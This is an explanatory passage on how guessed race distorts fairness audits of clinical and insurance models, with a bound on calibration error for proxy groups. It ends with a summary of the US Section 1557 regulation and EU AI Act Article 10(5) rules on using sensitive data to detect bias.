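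Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show why such guesses tend to make disparities look smaller. Each guessed group contains some members of other groups, so its average is a mixture. With two groups, and errors that are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap is

true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *a* and *b* are the shares of people in each guessed group who really belong to it. If a model misses 40% of cases in Black patients and 20% in White patients, and *a* and *b* are 80% and 90%, an audit will find a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

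Errors in guessed race that depend on where people live can instead make a gap look larger. The study used car insurance prices and data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. A version of the guessing method that also uses first names put 379,681 voters in the Black group, of whom 74% had described themselves as Black and 22% as White. Based on stated race, Black voters faced premiums that were on average $2.66 a month higher than those White voters faced. Mixing voters of different races in the guessed groups would alone have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with guessed race was $3.42.

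The likely reason is that both the method and insurance prices depend on addresses. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, where premiums tended to be higher. A clinical audit could go wrong in the same way. Black patients who live in segregated areas with few clinics would be over-represented in the group the method labels Black, so the audit could overstate the problems of Black patients in general and overlook those who live elsewhere.

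Guessed groups can still give a limit on how badly calibrated a model might be. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove that the calibration error for a true group is at most

*E* + min(*q*, √(*M* × *q*))

*E* is the calibration error for the guessed group, *q* is the share of all patients whose membership is guessed wrong, and *M* is the model's mean squared error. An auditor can calculate all three without knowing the race of the patients in the audit, as long as someone has measured *q* on other data. Multicalibrating the model on the guessed groups reduces *E*, which tightens the limit.

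The test used 127,118 chest X-rays, a model that detects fluid around the lungs, and other models that predict sex and race from the images. Multicalibration lowered the limit for the worst-affected group from 0.42 to 0.13.

These limits can allow large errors within small groups, because the formula multiplies each group's calibration error by the group's share of all patients. For a group that makes up a fifth of patients, a limit of 0.13 allows an average error of 65 percentage points within the group. The actual error would normally be much smaller, but the limit alone cannot rule out a serious problem. A low value of *q* can mislead in the same way. If 4% of patients belong to a group, a method that never assigns anyone to it is wrong for only 4% of patients.

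### US and EU rules

Two sets of rules adopted in 2024 affect these choices, although later amendments or court rulings may have changed their details. In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation under it covers "patient care decision support tools", which include simple scores and AI models. From May 2025, it required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use.

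The regulation does not ban protected attributes as inputs. PREVENT and CHA2DS2-VASc both use age and sex, so hospitals have to consider them under the duty to identify tools that use protected attributes. A model that uses zip code and insurance but no protected attribute appears to fall outside that duty, even though it may produce larger disparities. The general ban on discrimination still applies to its use.

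The EU's AI Act addresses the shortage of data for audits. European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health, but Article 10(5) of the Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to use such data to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, such as synthetic records, must not be enough. Providers must limit access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones. Even with permission, a developer in a country whose hospitals do not record ethnicity would still have to collect the data or guess each patient's ethnicity.
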